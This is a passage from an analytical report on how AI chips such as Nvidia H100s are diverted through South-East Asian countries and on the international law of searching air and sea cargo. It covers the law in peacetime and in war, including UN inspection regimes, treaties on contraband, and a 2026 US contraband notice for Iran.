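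A court may not settle any of this soon, because the Act excludes most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agencies. The question might first come up when a company contests a penalty. The Bureau may not fully support the rule. Its press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

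### Is diversion more likely in the five countries?

The Bureau describes the five countries' risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. The first is a factual claim, and the second is a judgement about how much risk to accept. The rule's summary gives no figures for either.

Much of the evidence people cite concerns trade or renting, neither of which is diversion. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. Import figures can also mislead. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's 2025 financial year, but mostly because customers received invoices there. A Singaporean minister told Parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

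In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion among analysts, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That figure looks high if it means capacity already built, since more recent reporting puts Malaysia's total at 1.4 gigawatts. Renting to ByteDance was lawful on the usual reading of the rules at the time.

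The best-documented example from Indonesia also involves renting. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H100, for a Shanghai AI company to use. The sale was apparently legal. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new limit, so a supplier would now need a licence for such a sale.

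Court cases are better evidence of diversion, but few of their allegations have been through a trial. The table lists the main cases as they stood on the date shown.

| Case | Quantity | Countries on the alleged route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Fraud charges against three men |
| California, August 2025 | More than 20 shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Charges against two people |
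| Texas, October 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Mainly from US warehouses | Guilty pleas by a company and its owner |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Charges against four people |
| New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold, of which at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | A company in South-East Asia | Charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

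If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, the $510 million in the New York case would buy about 1,275 servers, or 10,200 chips. That is far more than in any of the other cases, but the dollar figure comes from prosecutors. The Singapore charges are for lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, and they don't establish that the servers reached China.

The cases came to light in different ways. An anonymous tip started the Singaporean investigation. In the California case, an American official making an on-site check in Singapore could not confirm that one shipment had arrived. In the Florida case, agents stopped some of the goods before they left. Cases like these reflect where investigators had a lead as much as where most diversion happens.

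The guilty pleas in Texas are the strongest evidence that chips went to China illegally, but they reveal little about the five countries. According to related charges, buyers had claimed that chips were going to places including Thailand and Taiwan, but Taiwan isn't on the Bureau's list.

The largest allegation in the press concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China. Nobody has shown publicly how many of those chips, if any, went to unauthorised users. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that US officials had wanted to blacklist the company.

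Independent estimates of total smuggling are much higher than the totals in the court cases. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Texas pleas would be 6,400 chips. Some of the difference is presumably undetected smuggling. But the Bureau can't use an estimate with such a wide range to identify which countries the chips passed through.

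The evidence for putting Malaysia and Singapore on the list is fairly good, because several independent cases point to the same route. There is some evidence for listing Thailand. The Indonesian evidence is about renting, which the data-centre limit already covers. None of these cases involves Brazil, so the Bureau either has information that it hasn't published or is acting on a suspicion about the future. To show that the risk is higher than normal, the Bureau would have to compare the share of chips diverted in each country, because a country that imports more chips will produce more cases even if its traders are just as honest.

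### What Malaysia and Singapore do themselves

In July 2025, Malaysia used the catch-all section of its Strategic Trade Act to require a permit for exports of American AI chips. This allowed it to act within days and without adopting the American list. The disclosure law that its trade minister announced in November 2026 would add information about chips entering the country. Neither measure would stop a Malaysian data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company.

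Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act can apply both to exports and to goods that only pass through the port. But it covers only goods on Singapore's own list, which follows the multilateral regimes, and unlisted goods that might be for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a server that needs an American licence might not need a Singaporean permit. This helps to explain why prosecutors in the $390 million case charged the three men with fraud, since deceiving a supplier is a crime in Singapore whether or not Singapore restricts the goods.

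The two governments also object to enforcing American law. Singapore's government told Parliament in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it would not let companies use their links with Singapore to evade those controls. Malaysian ministers have said that their country recognises only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. Malaysia did agree to align with American export controls in a trade agreement signed in October 2025, and opposition politicians attacked this as a surrender of sovereignty. The agreement's status became doubtful in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce.

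Close American allies made the same objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not claim authority over people abroad on the basis of the goods they held. Britain and France told companies to carry out their contracts, and Washington withdrew the controls within five months.

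Washington gave way to allies that made the equipment themselves. Malaysia has less to bargain with because it wants chips that it can't make. China, which makes some chips, has also objected, but on different grounds. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that the Chinese government called the rule contrary to the consensus between the two countries' leaders.

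The Bureau responds to such objections mostly by pointing to consequences. In the November rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a worse country group, and that it could add the companies involved to its Entity List, the export blacklist. Cooperation with the Bureau also counts in a country's favour when one of its companies applies for a licence. These measures don't answer the legal argument about sovereignty, but they may not need to, because a Malaysian operator that complies fully with Malaysian law when it rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai can still lose its supply of American chips.

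## Who may search cargo on its way in peacetime?

American export rules apply to an H100 wherever it goes, but they don't give American officers the right to search it everywhere. In peacetime, a government may search cargo on its own territory, including its ports and airports. On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it. Other governments need that state's consent to search the ship, with a few narrow exceptions.

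### By air

AI servers usually cross oceans by plane because they are worth so much for their weight. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $400,000 and weighs 200 kg in its packaging. At $6 a kilogram, flying it costs $1,200, or 0.3% of its price. Sending it by sea would cost less but might take four weeks longer, and at 8% interest the delay alone would cost the buyer about $2,450. A large freighter plane can carry about 100 tonnes, or 500 of these servers. Their 4,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 63 million, more than five times the data-centre limit in the November 2026 rule.

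The exporting state has the first chance to search. US officers can open a crate at a Californian airport and stop an airline from loading it. US regulations also let them order a carrier to return or unload an export that has already left, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it breaks the rules. Such an order depends on the threat of penalties and doesn't allow US officers to board a plane abroad. It also covers only exports from the United States. If a server ships from Taiwan, Taiwanese customs officers can search it there, but US officers may never have an opportunity to search it.

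The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, governs searches at the other airports on the route. Article 16 lets each member state search other members' aircraft on landing or departure, "without unreasonable delay". Officers don't have to suspect anything or get permission from the country where the plane is registered. Singapore can therefore search a Chinese cargo plane that stops there on its way to Shanghai.

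Cargo on a plane is almost impossible to inspect between airports. A country can sometimes order a plane in its airspace to land, but the Chicago Convention bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Over the high seas, nobody has a practical way to inspect a plane. Because AI chips usually travel by air, the law on boarding ships matters much less for them than for oil or missiles.

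Direct flights leave few places to search. If smugglers fly servers from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou, only Malaysia and China can inspect the plane on the ground. An American official who wants to stop that flight has to persuade Malaysia to do it.

### Freedom of transit

Trade law limits what a transit country may do with passing cargo. Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, requires members to let goods cross their territory by the most convenient routes. Members may not discriminate by the goods' origin, destination or owner. They may require the goods to go through customs but may not delay them unnecessarily. The article covers air cargo, including goods that change planes or wait in a warehouse.

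A state can open a suspicious crate without breaching these duties, but holding every American chip for a month would be hard to defend. Malaysia's permit rule comes fairly close to that, because it requires 30 days' notice for American AI chips in transit.

Malaysia could respond with Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or supplies for a military, or takes place during a war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph allows action that the UN Charter requires.

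Governments disagree about who decides whether the exception applies. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security measures. The panel decided it could check whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and upheld the restrictions. The United States still holds that each state judges for itself, and it said much the same when China complained about American chip controls in December 2022.

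The WTO's security exception fits the United States better than a non-aligned state, because it protects a state's own security interests. Malaysia, for example, would have to explain why a server on its way from Taiwan to China threatens Malaysian security. Keeping access to American chips is a good reason to cooperate with Washington, but mainly an economic one. The practical risk of relying on the exception is still small, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

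### By sea

A buyer who isn't in a hurry can still have servers sent by ship. Customs officers can search the containers at any port where the ship calls, but they have much less power over a ship that is only passing through. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, for example, may not hamper ordinary traffic through the Strait of Malacca to look for chips.

On the high seas, Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over a ship, apart from exceptional cases in treaties. ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*, an analysis by the law professor Frederic Kirgis, explains that most of the convention's rules also apply to non-parties such as the United States. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without permission if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

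- piracy;
- slave trading;
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it;
- that the ship has no nationality;
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship.

Carrying missiles or smuggled chips is not among them.

The case of the So San, a cargo ship from North Korea, showed in December 2002 that a right to board can be of little use. Two Spanish warships patrolling for al-Qaeda fighters intercepted the ship about 600 miles off Yemen. It flew no flag, and *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* (Kerr) quotes an American spokesman as saying that its name and signs of nationality were obscured. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that it kept manoeuvring after three warning shots, so Spanish marines shot through cables above the deck and commandos came down by rope from a helicopter. The cargo list mentioned 40,000 sacks of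 cement, but there were also 15 Scud missiles under the sacks.

Boarding the ship was lawful because it appeared to have no nationality. But no treaty stopped North Korea from selling missiles to Yemen, and carrying weapons at sea isn't an offence in itself. A state at war can seize contraband going to its enemy, but ASIL calls this argument for seizing the missiles weak because Yemen was not an enemy in any war. On 11 December the White House said that it had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". The missiles went on to Yemen after its government gave Washington a promise about them.

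A ship carrying smuggled H100s would probably fly a flag, so a foreign warship couldn't board it without permission. If it had no flag, the United States would have a somewhat better case for keeping the cargo than it had with the So San, because smuggling the chips would have broken American law. The United States made a similar claim in December 2025, when the Coast Guard seized an oil tanker, the Skipper, in international waters under a warrant from a federal judge. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* explains that the tanker appeared to be registered in Guyana, but Guyana denied this, which left the ship stateless. Lawyers disagree about whether any country may enforce its own laws on a ship just because the ship has no flag.

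### Boarding agreements

The release of the So San embarrassed Washington, according to SIPRI. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to help stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative is a political commitment without a treaty, and it gives no government a new right to board ships. The United States therefore signed boarding agreements with eleven states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have some of the largest ship registries.

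The U.S. State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) shows how these agreements work. If the crew of an American ship has reasonable grounds to suspect a Marshallese vessel, the U.S. government sends the Marshall Islands a request with the vessel's name, its position and the basis for the suspicion. The Marshall Islands can search the vessel itself, let the Americans search it, search it jointly with them or refuse. If it doesn't respond within four hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may board. The Arms Control Association reports a two-hour limit in the agreements with Panama and Liberia.

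If the flag state does not reply to a request, the Americans have fewer powers under this agreement than if it explicitly consents. They may check documents, question people and search the ship, but they need further permission to detain it or its cargo. The flag state also has the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute, although it can waive it. The Americans could therefore find suspect cargo and have to leave it on board.

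The agreement covers equipment "of whatever nature or type" destined for use in developing, making or delivering weapons of mass destruction. An H100 going to a nuclear weapons laboratory could qualify, but the same chip going to a company that trains chatbots would not. The Americans therefore need evidence about the customer before they ask to board.

China has not signed a boarding agreement. When the Proliferation Security Initiative was new, Chinese and Russian officials questioned whether intercepting cargo in transit was legal, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia later joined the initiative, but China has not.

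### Security Council inspections

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every member state, including those that never signed an agreement. It did this in stages for North Korea. Its *Resolution 1874* (2009) asked states that had reasonable grounds to suspect banned goods to inspect cargo on their territory and, with the flag state's consent, ships on the high seas. A flag state that refuses consent must send the ship to a convenient port, where the local authorities inspect it. The flag state can therefore decide who carries out the search but can't lawfully prevent one. States must also seize any banned goods they find, which gives them the legal authority to seize cargo that was missing in the So San case.

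In 2016 the Security Council began requiring states to inspect cargo on land even without grounds for suspicion, as King's College London's *New UN and US sanctions on North Korea* (2016) explains. Resolution 2270, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), covers all cargo going to or from North Korea, including cargo that only passes through an airport or free trade zone. It also requires states to deny take-off, landing and overflight to any plane they have reasonable grounds to believe is carrying banned goods, unless the plane lands for inspection or in an emergency.

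The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375* (2017) added a penalty for ships. If the flag state neither consents to a search nor sends the ship to port, or the ship disobeys, the Council's sanctions committee must consider blacklisting the ship. If the committee blacklists it, the flag state must remove it from its register. A ship that finds no new flag becomes stateless, and any warship may board it under Article 110. But the committee decides by consensus, so any Council member can block a blacklisting.

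An officer can classify an AI server bound for North Korea without working out its TPP, because Resolution 2397 of December 2017 bans supplying the country with anything in two chapters of the international customs code, and those chapters include computers.

The rules for Iran are weaker. Resolution 1929 (United Nations, 2010) notes that states "may request" inspections on the high seas with the flag state's consent. If the flag state refuses, the resolution doesn't require it to send the ship to port.

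| Basis for the search | Suspicion required | Consent required | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 110, ship without nationality | Reasonable grounds to suspect that it has none | None | The warship may still board |
| Marshall Islands agreement | Reasonable grounds to suspect a cargo related to weapons of mass destruction | Flag state; silence can count | No boarding under the agreement |
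| Resolution 1874, at sea | Reasonable grounds to believe that it carries banned goods | Flag state | Flag state must send the ship to port |
| Resolution 2270, on land | A link to North Korea | None beyond the state where the cargo is | That state must inspect anyway |
| Resolution 2375, at sea | Reasonable grounds to believe that it carries banned goods | Flag state | As in 1874, with possible blacklisting and loss of registration |
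| Resolution 1929, at sea | Reasonable grounds to believe that it carries banned goods | Flag state | No duty to send the ship to port |

Governments also disagree about whether resolution 1929 is in force. The Council lifted it as part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but the old sanctions could return automatically if Iran broke the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* treats the sanctions as back in force from 27 September 2025. Russia and China say that the three governments had no right to trigger the snapback, and that the Council's involvement ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired. The Russian ambassador specifically denied that resolution 1929 had returned, according to *Russia, China veto US resolution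 about Iran sanctions*, by the Iranian outlet Mehr News.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and couldn't do any work. Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions still bound every member state. Whether the snapback restored the sanctions matters in Malaysia because its government recognises only UN sanctions. If it did, a customs officer in Port Klang who finds banned goods on their way to Iran has a duty to seize them under resolution 1929. Otherwise, the officer has to rely on Malaysian law.

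The Security Council can let states board ships without the flag state's consent, which it did not do for North Korea or Iran. *Security Council authorizes high seas inspections off Libya's coast* (2016) reports that in June 2016 the Council unanimously authorised such inspections of ships off Libya suspected of carrying illicit weapons, provided that states first tried in good faith to get consent. A similar resolution on AI chips bound for China could pass only if China voted for it or abstained.

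## May neutral cargo be searched in war, and are AI chips contraband?

A state at war may stop neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters and search them for contraband, which is goods bound for the enemy that could help it fight. It doesn't need the consent of the ship's flag state, which is normally required in peacetime. AI chips can be contraband if they are bound for the enemy. In April 2026, the United States put integrated circuits and computers on the contraband list for its war with Iran.

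A dispute over trade or technology does not give a state the wartime right to search neutral ships. The Department of the Navy's *Law of Naval Warfare*, a US manual from 1955, applies the rules on such searches to declared wars and to other hostilities in which American naval forces take part. The United States and China are not fighting, so American warships have no wartime right to search ships for chips bound for China.

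Blockade is a separate power that lets a state stop every ship entering or leaving a blockaded coast, whatever it carries, but under the traditional rule only in the area where the state's warships maintain the blockade. Raina (2026), in *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare*, explains that contraband rules have no such geographical limit but cover only goods going to the enemy. A contraband list therefore matters most for ships far from the enemy's coast, including those heading for neutral ports.

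### Treaties that limited the list and the search

In 1778 France and the United States signed a Treaty of Amity and Commerce that set out what each could do to the other's ships if one was at war and the other neutral. Its list of contraband included cannon, gunpowder, saltpetre, swords, helmets and horses, and ended with "all other warlike instruments". A second list covered goods that were never contraband, such as cloth, iron, coal, grain and ships' masts, and ended with all goods not "worked into the form of any instrument or thing prepared for war". Under that wording, an H100 could pass freely even if it were bound for an enemy army, because its maker did not prepare it for war.

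The treaty also limited how a warship could search a merchant ship. The warship had to stay out of cannon range and send a boat, and "two or three men only" could go aboard. The master showed them a passport for the ship. If the ship was heading for an enemy port and there were good grounds for suspicion, he also had to show certificates for the cargo. Even if the certificates listed contraband, the boarding party could not open chests or casks until the cargo was on shore and officers of an admiralty court were present.

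These limits worked only while both governments respected them. In 1797 France began seizing American ships whose crew lists were not in the form it demanded, and in 1798 Congress declared the treaty void.

Governments later tried to agree on general rules. At the Hague conference of 1907, they disagreed so deeply about contraband and searches that they left both out of the convention on neutrality at sea, according to *Modern Maritime Neutrality Law*. Ten naval powers tried again in London and in 1909 signed a declaration that divided goods into three classes.

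| Class | Examples | When a warring state could seize them |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Guns, ammunition, warships | On the way to enemy territory or forces, even through a neutral port |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, railway and telegraph equipment | On the way to the enemy's government or armed forces, and normally only if the ship was going to unload them in an enemy port |
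| Free list | Raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, office equipment | Never |

A warring state could add goods to the first two classes by notifying other governments, but it could add goods to absolute contraband only if they were used exclusively for war. AI chips also have civilian uses, so they would not have qualified. They would probably have been conditional contraband, like telegraph equipment, although a lawyer might have argued that a server was an office requisite and belonged on the free list.

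The Declaration of London never entered into force because no government ratified it. The British House of Commons passed the bill needed for ratification, but the House of Lords rejected it in December 1911. Opponents worried mainly about food, most of which Britain imported. Under the Declaration, a warring state could presume that food was for the enemy's forces if it was bound for a fortified place or a military base. Tucker's *The Law of War and Neutrality at Sea*, a US Naval War College study from the 1950s, quotes the American lawyer John Bassett Moore's warning that "practically every important port" was fortified. By 1915 Germany had declared almost every major port in the British Isles to be a fortified place or a base.

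### How the lists grew after 1914

The warring governments provisionally adopted the Declaration when war began in 1914, then gradually abandoned it. Britain made rubber absolute contraband in October 1914 and raw cotton in August 1915, although both had been on the free list. In April 1916 it dropped the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband and published a single alphabetical list of several hundred articles, according to *Prize law during the world war*.

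By 1917 the US Navy had stopped trying to list every contraband article and used a few broad categories instead. Britain did the same in 1939, with four categories of absolute contraband and one of conditional contraband, which covered food and clothing. One of the absolute categories included machines "necessary or convenient for carrying on hostile operation". That description is so broad that it would easily cover an AI server, as well as ordinary office equipment such as a typewriter.

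Governments justified the longer lists by arguing that modern armies could use almost anything, and that enemy governments controlled all imports, so nobody could separate civilian goods from military ones. Tucker agrees that an army will use part of almost any kind of goods, but he points out that this was also true before 1914 and did not make those goods absolute contraband then. This fact also doesn't show where a particular shipment will end up. If an enemy country imports 10,000 H100s and its army gets 1,000, any given chip has a 90% chance of going to someone else.

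### Following cargo through neutral ports

Germany bordered several neutral countries in both world wars. A trader could supply it by shipping goods to Rotterdam and sending them on by train. If the cargo's status had depended only on the ship's destination, it would have been safe from capture for the whole sea voyage.

The doctrine of continuous voyage closes this loophole by judging cargo on its final destination. American courts first applied it to contraband during the Civil War, over the objections of most governments and legal writers. The Declaration of London accepted it for absolute contraband but not conditional contraband. Britain dropped that compromise soon after the First World War began, and Germany did the same in 1915.

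A search at sea reveals little about a cargo's final destination, because the papers may truthfully name a buyer in Rotterdam without mentioning his customer in Berlin. Warships therefore began sending neutral ships to a control port, where officials could hold them while looking for other evidence, such as intelligence about the buyer. The evidence went to a prize court, a court in the warring state that decides whether that state may keep a captured ship or cargo.

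The warring state only had to show reasonable suspicion. The owner then had to prove the goods had an innocent destination. British rules made this harder by presuming an enemy destination if, for example, the papers named no real recipient or the recipient had previously sent contraband to the enemy.

Processing goods in a neutral country didn't necessarily protect them. In 1917 a British prize court considered leather bound for Sweden, where a manufacturer was going to make it into boots for German forces. The court rejected the argument that turning the leather into boots made it part of Sweden's ordinary stock of goods.

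#### Rationing

Britain also compared a neutral country's total imports with its normal needs. If Denmark usually imported 10,000 tonnes of a product and now ordered 30,000, British officials could presume that the extra 20,000 tonnes would go to Germany or replace Danish goods sent there. In effect, they rationed the neutral country's imports. Tucker reports that British courts accepted such statistics as grounds for seizing a cargo, but he found no case in which a court condemned one on statistics alone.

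Rationing would be especially crude for AI chips because normal demand changes so fast. Suppose a neutral country imported 20,000, 60,000 and 180,000 chips in the three years before a war. The average is about 87,000, but if imports kept tripling, the country would import 540,000 the next year. A ration set at the average would block 84% of those imports. If demand instead stayed at 180,000, a ration of 540,000 would leave 360,000 chips for possible resale to the enemy. Officials could also be misled by sales data, since Nvidia bills many customers in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere.

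#### Navicerts

Traders lost a lot of money while their ships waited in control ports. Britain therefore offered navicerts, certificates that its representatives issued at the port of loading after investigating the cargo. A ship whose whole cargo had navicerts could expect to pass British patrols with little delay, though Britain could still stop it if new suspicions arose.

The system was voluntary at first, but from 31 July 1940 Britain treated the lack of a navicert as grounds for presuming that goods were going to the enemy, so traders had little choice. Britain also made agreements with groups of merchants in neutral countries, starting with the Netherlands Overseas Trust in 1915. The merchants guaranteed that their imports would not reach the enemy, and Britain usually let them through.

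The United States runs something similar for humanitarian cargo going to Iran. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Marine Security Bulletin* (2026) lists 14 pieces of information that shipping companies must send the US Navy, including the ship's previous names, a description of the cargo and every page of the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). The Navy can still board a ship it has approved.

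A navicert for AI chips could list their serial numbers and the data centre due to receive them. It would save the Navy from opening containers at sea, but would show only where the chips were supposed to go when they left.

### The rules today

No general treaty has replaced the Declaration of London. The usual reference is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), in which a group of lawyers and naval experts set out what they took to be the existing law. The manual doesn't bind governments, though many navies rely on it. Its main rules on neutral cargo are:

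- A warship may stop and search a neutral merchant ship outside neutral waters if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it is subject to capture, for example because it is carrying contraband.
- If a search at sea is impossible or unsafe, the warship may send the ship to a suitable port for the search.
- The warring state must publish a contraband list before it captures neutral goods, and the list must be "reasonably specific". Goods that are not on the list are free.
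- A neutral ship going to a neutral port is exempt from search if a warship of the same nationality escorts it, the flag state guarantees that it carries no contraband, and the escort's commander answers questions about the ship and its cargo.
- Military aircraft may intercept a neutral civil aircraft outside neutral airspace on similar grounds and order it to land for a search.

AI chips usually travel by air, so the rule on aircraft matters most for them. In war, a fighter pilot can order a cargo plane over the high seas to land.

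A warship can't lawfully search a ship in neutral waters, which usually extend 12 nautical miles from a neutral country's coast. It therefore can't search a container of servers once the ship carrying it is close to Port Klang. On the open sea, the crew of a large container ship usually can't move the stacks to let a boarding party reach a particular container, so the warship would probably have to send the ship to a port to be searched.

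A neutral government has no duty to stop its traders from supplying either side. As Raina explains, the Hague rules of 1907 leave neutral states free to allow the export or transit of arms and anything else an army can use. A Malaysian company that ships H100s to a warring state therefore doesn't violate international law, but it risks losing the goods.

The shipowner may lose the ship too. Under the Declaration of London, a court could condemn a ship if contraband made up more than half of its cargo by value, weight, volume or freight charge, and Tucker reports that this rule became widely accepted. A ship might carry 100 AI servers worth $400,000 each and 10,000 tonnes of other goods worth $35 million. The servers would weigh about 20 tonnes, or 0.2% of the cargo, but would make up 53% of its value, enough for a court to condemn the ship under this rule if they were contraband.

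Refusing a search can be dangerous, because a warship may attack a merchant ship that is suspected of carrying contraband and clearly refuses to stop after a warning. The Korea Times' *US military says it disabled another ship attempting to breach Iran blockade* (2026) reports that American forces had disabled at least 15 ships by late November. In June, a strike on one tanker killed three Indian sailors.

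States have seldom used the law of contraband in recent conflicts, and some of its details remain unsettled, according to Fink's *Awakening the Law of Contraband in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. Lawyers disagree most about goods with both civilian and military uses. The San Remo Manual has a single definition of contraband, covering goods that may be "susceptible for use in armed conflict" and whose final destination is territory under enemy control. It doesn't require evidence that the enemy's army will get them. According to Raina, both this manual and *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, a more recent restatement, treat the practice of the world wars as having ended the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband.

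Raina doubts that the practice of the world wars changed the law so completely. Governments at the time often defended their measures as reprisals for the other side's violations, which is different from claiming they were normally lawful. His argument is strongest for goods such as AI chips, which have large civilian markets. If the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband survives, a warring state needs evidence of military or government use before it can seize them. Otherwise, it could seize even a server bound for a hospital in the enemy's capital.

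### The American notice of April 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports on 13 April. Three days later it published a notice about contraband, reproduced in *Blockade Update* (2026) by the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which passes naval warnings on to merchant ships. In the notice, the Navy claims a right to search ships suspected of carrying contraband "regardless of location" and to capture contraband bound for Iran anywhere outside neutral territory.

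The Navy calls its list non-exhaustive. The list has no entry specifically for AI chips and no performance threshold, but four entries could cover them.

| Entry | Class | Condition for capture, besides a destination in Iran | Would it cover H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Microelectronics and Integrated Circuits" | Conditional | Circumstances indicate military end use | Yes, if the condition is met |
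| "Computing Systems" | Conditional | Circumstances indicate use in military command and control, intelligence systems or cyber warfare | Yes, in a server, if the condition is met |
| "Specialized electronics", under nuclear material | Conditional | The equipment could be used in developing nuclear weapons | Arguable |
| "Command and Control Systems" | Absolute | Someone designed the system specifically for military use | Only inside such a system |

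The first two conditions are different, so the same H100 could face a different test depending on whether it is shipped loose or in a server. Suppose an Iranian missile laboratory orders eight chips to design a new warhead. The military end use is enough if the chips are loose, but a server might not meet its test, because designing a warhead isn't obviously command and control, intelligence or cyber warfare. The Navy could still argue that the server contains integrated circuits, so the difference may not protect anyone in practice.

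The nuclear entry is potentially much broader, because it requires only that equipment could be used in developing nuclear weapons. An H100 can simulate a nuclear explosion. If "specialized electronics" includes AI chips, the Navy wouldn't need evidence of how a particular buyer planned to use them.

The entries for chips and computers also cover much ordinary hardware. A warship's crew doesn't have to calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), but "Microelectronics and Integrated Circuits" covers a washing machine's controller as well as an H100, and only evidence of military use separates the two. Lloyd's List's *US claims right to seize Iran-linked vessels anywhere beyond neutral waters* describes the whole list as effectively a total maritime embargo and notes that the test of military end use gives American forces a lot of discretion.

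#### Is the list lawful?

The Navy's use of a non-exhaustive list is hard to reconcile with the San Remo Manual, under which goods not on a contraband list are free from capture. A shipowner can't rely on that rule if the list is only a set of examples. This matters more for data-centre cooling equipment, which isn't clearly on the list, than for chips and servers, which are.

Raina's strongest criticism is of other entries. He calls it "manifestly unlawful" to capture goods because they contribute to Iran's "war-sustaining economy", which is the Navy's reason for including oil. Contraband must also be going to the enemy, and Iran mostly exports oil. EJIL:Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* makes the same point about American forces stopping tankers with Iranian oil in the Indian Ocean. Neither objection applies to AI chips, which Iran would import. Raina accepts that American measures may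 be defensible if limited to cargo with a military end use, which is the condition for integrated circuits. He is less sure that the United States can apply the doctrine of continuous voyage to conditional contraband.

Just Security's *Five “Blockades” and One Legal Problem* offers the clearest support, though it is otherwise critical of the notice. It concludes that stopping contraband bound for Iran's military appears to have a solid basis in the law of naval warfare, and cites the San Remo rule that allows this outside the area of fighting. But its summary table describes the authority as contested outside the conflict zone.

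The Navy's position is also easier to defend if the modern manuals are right that the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband has disappeared. In that case, the Navy could have treated every integrated circuit going to Iran as contraband, but it required signs of military use.

Some objections concern whether the war itself is legal. The UN Charter prohibits most uses of force, and Raina asks whether a state that starts a war illegally can use wartime powers against neutral ships. Another article in Just Security argues that the naval manuals may seem to justify operations that the Charter forbids. The New York Times' *Can the US blockade Iranian-linked ships anywhere in the world* quotes an analyst who thinks the blockade is probably legal to the extent that the military campaign is. The manuals don't resolve whether the campaign is legal, because they mostly describe how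 states may fight once a war has begun.

The chip entries have hardly been tested. Raina found that by early June, seven weeks after the notice, the United States had not seized any ship specifically under its contraband list. It lifted the blockade in June and restored it on 14 July. The July notice kept the general definition of contraband, but Lloyd's List's *US to reimpose blockade on Iran* reports that it wasn't immediately clear whether the definition included oil. It is also unclear whether it includes the chips and computers listed in April.

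### AI chips on three routes

Suppose the Iranian military wants to use 50 servers containing 400 H100s. It could have the servers shipped to Iran, buy them through a neutral country, or rent them in a neutral country and leave them there.

#### Straight to Iran

If a ship is carrying the servers to the port of Bandar Abbas, the blockade allows the US Navy to stop it whatever the cargo is. The contraband list matters if there is no blockade, or if the Navy wants to intercept the ship far from Iran. In either case, the Navy has to show signs of military use under the April notice. A delivery address at a Revolutionary Guard base would be enough, but a university address would not be, unless the Navy could rely on the nuclear entry or had evidence that the university was working for the military.

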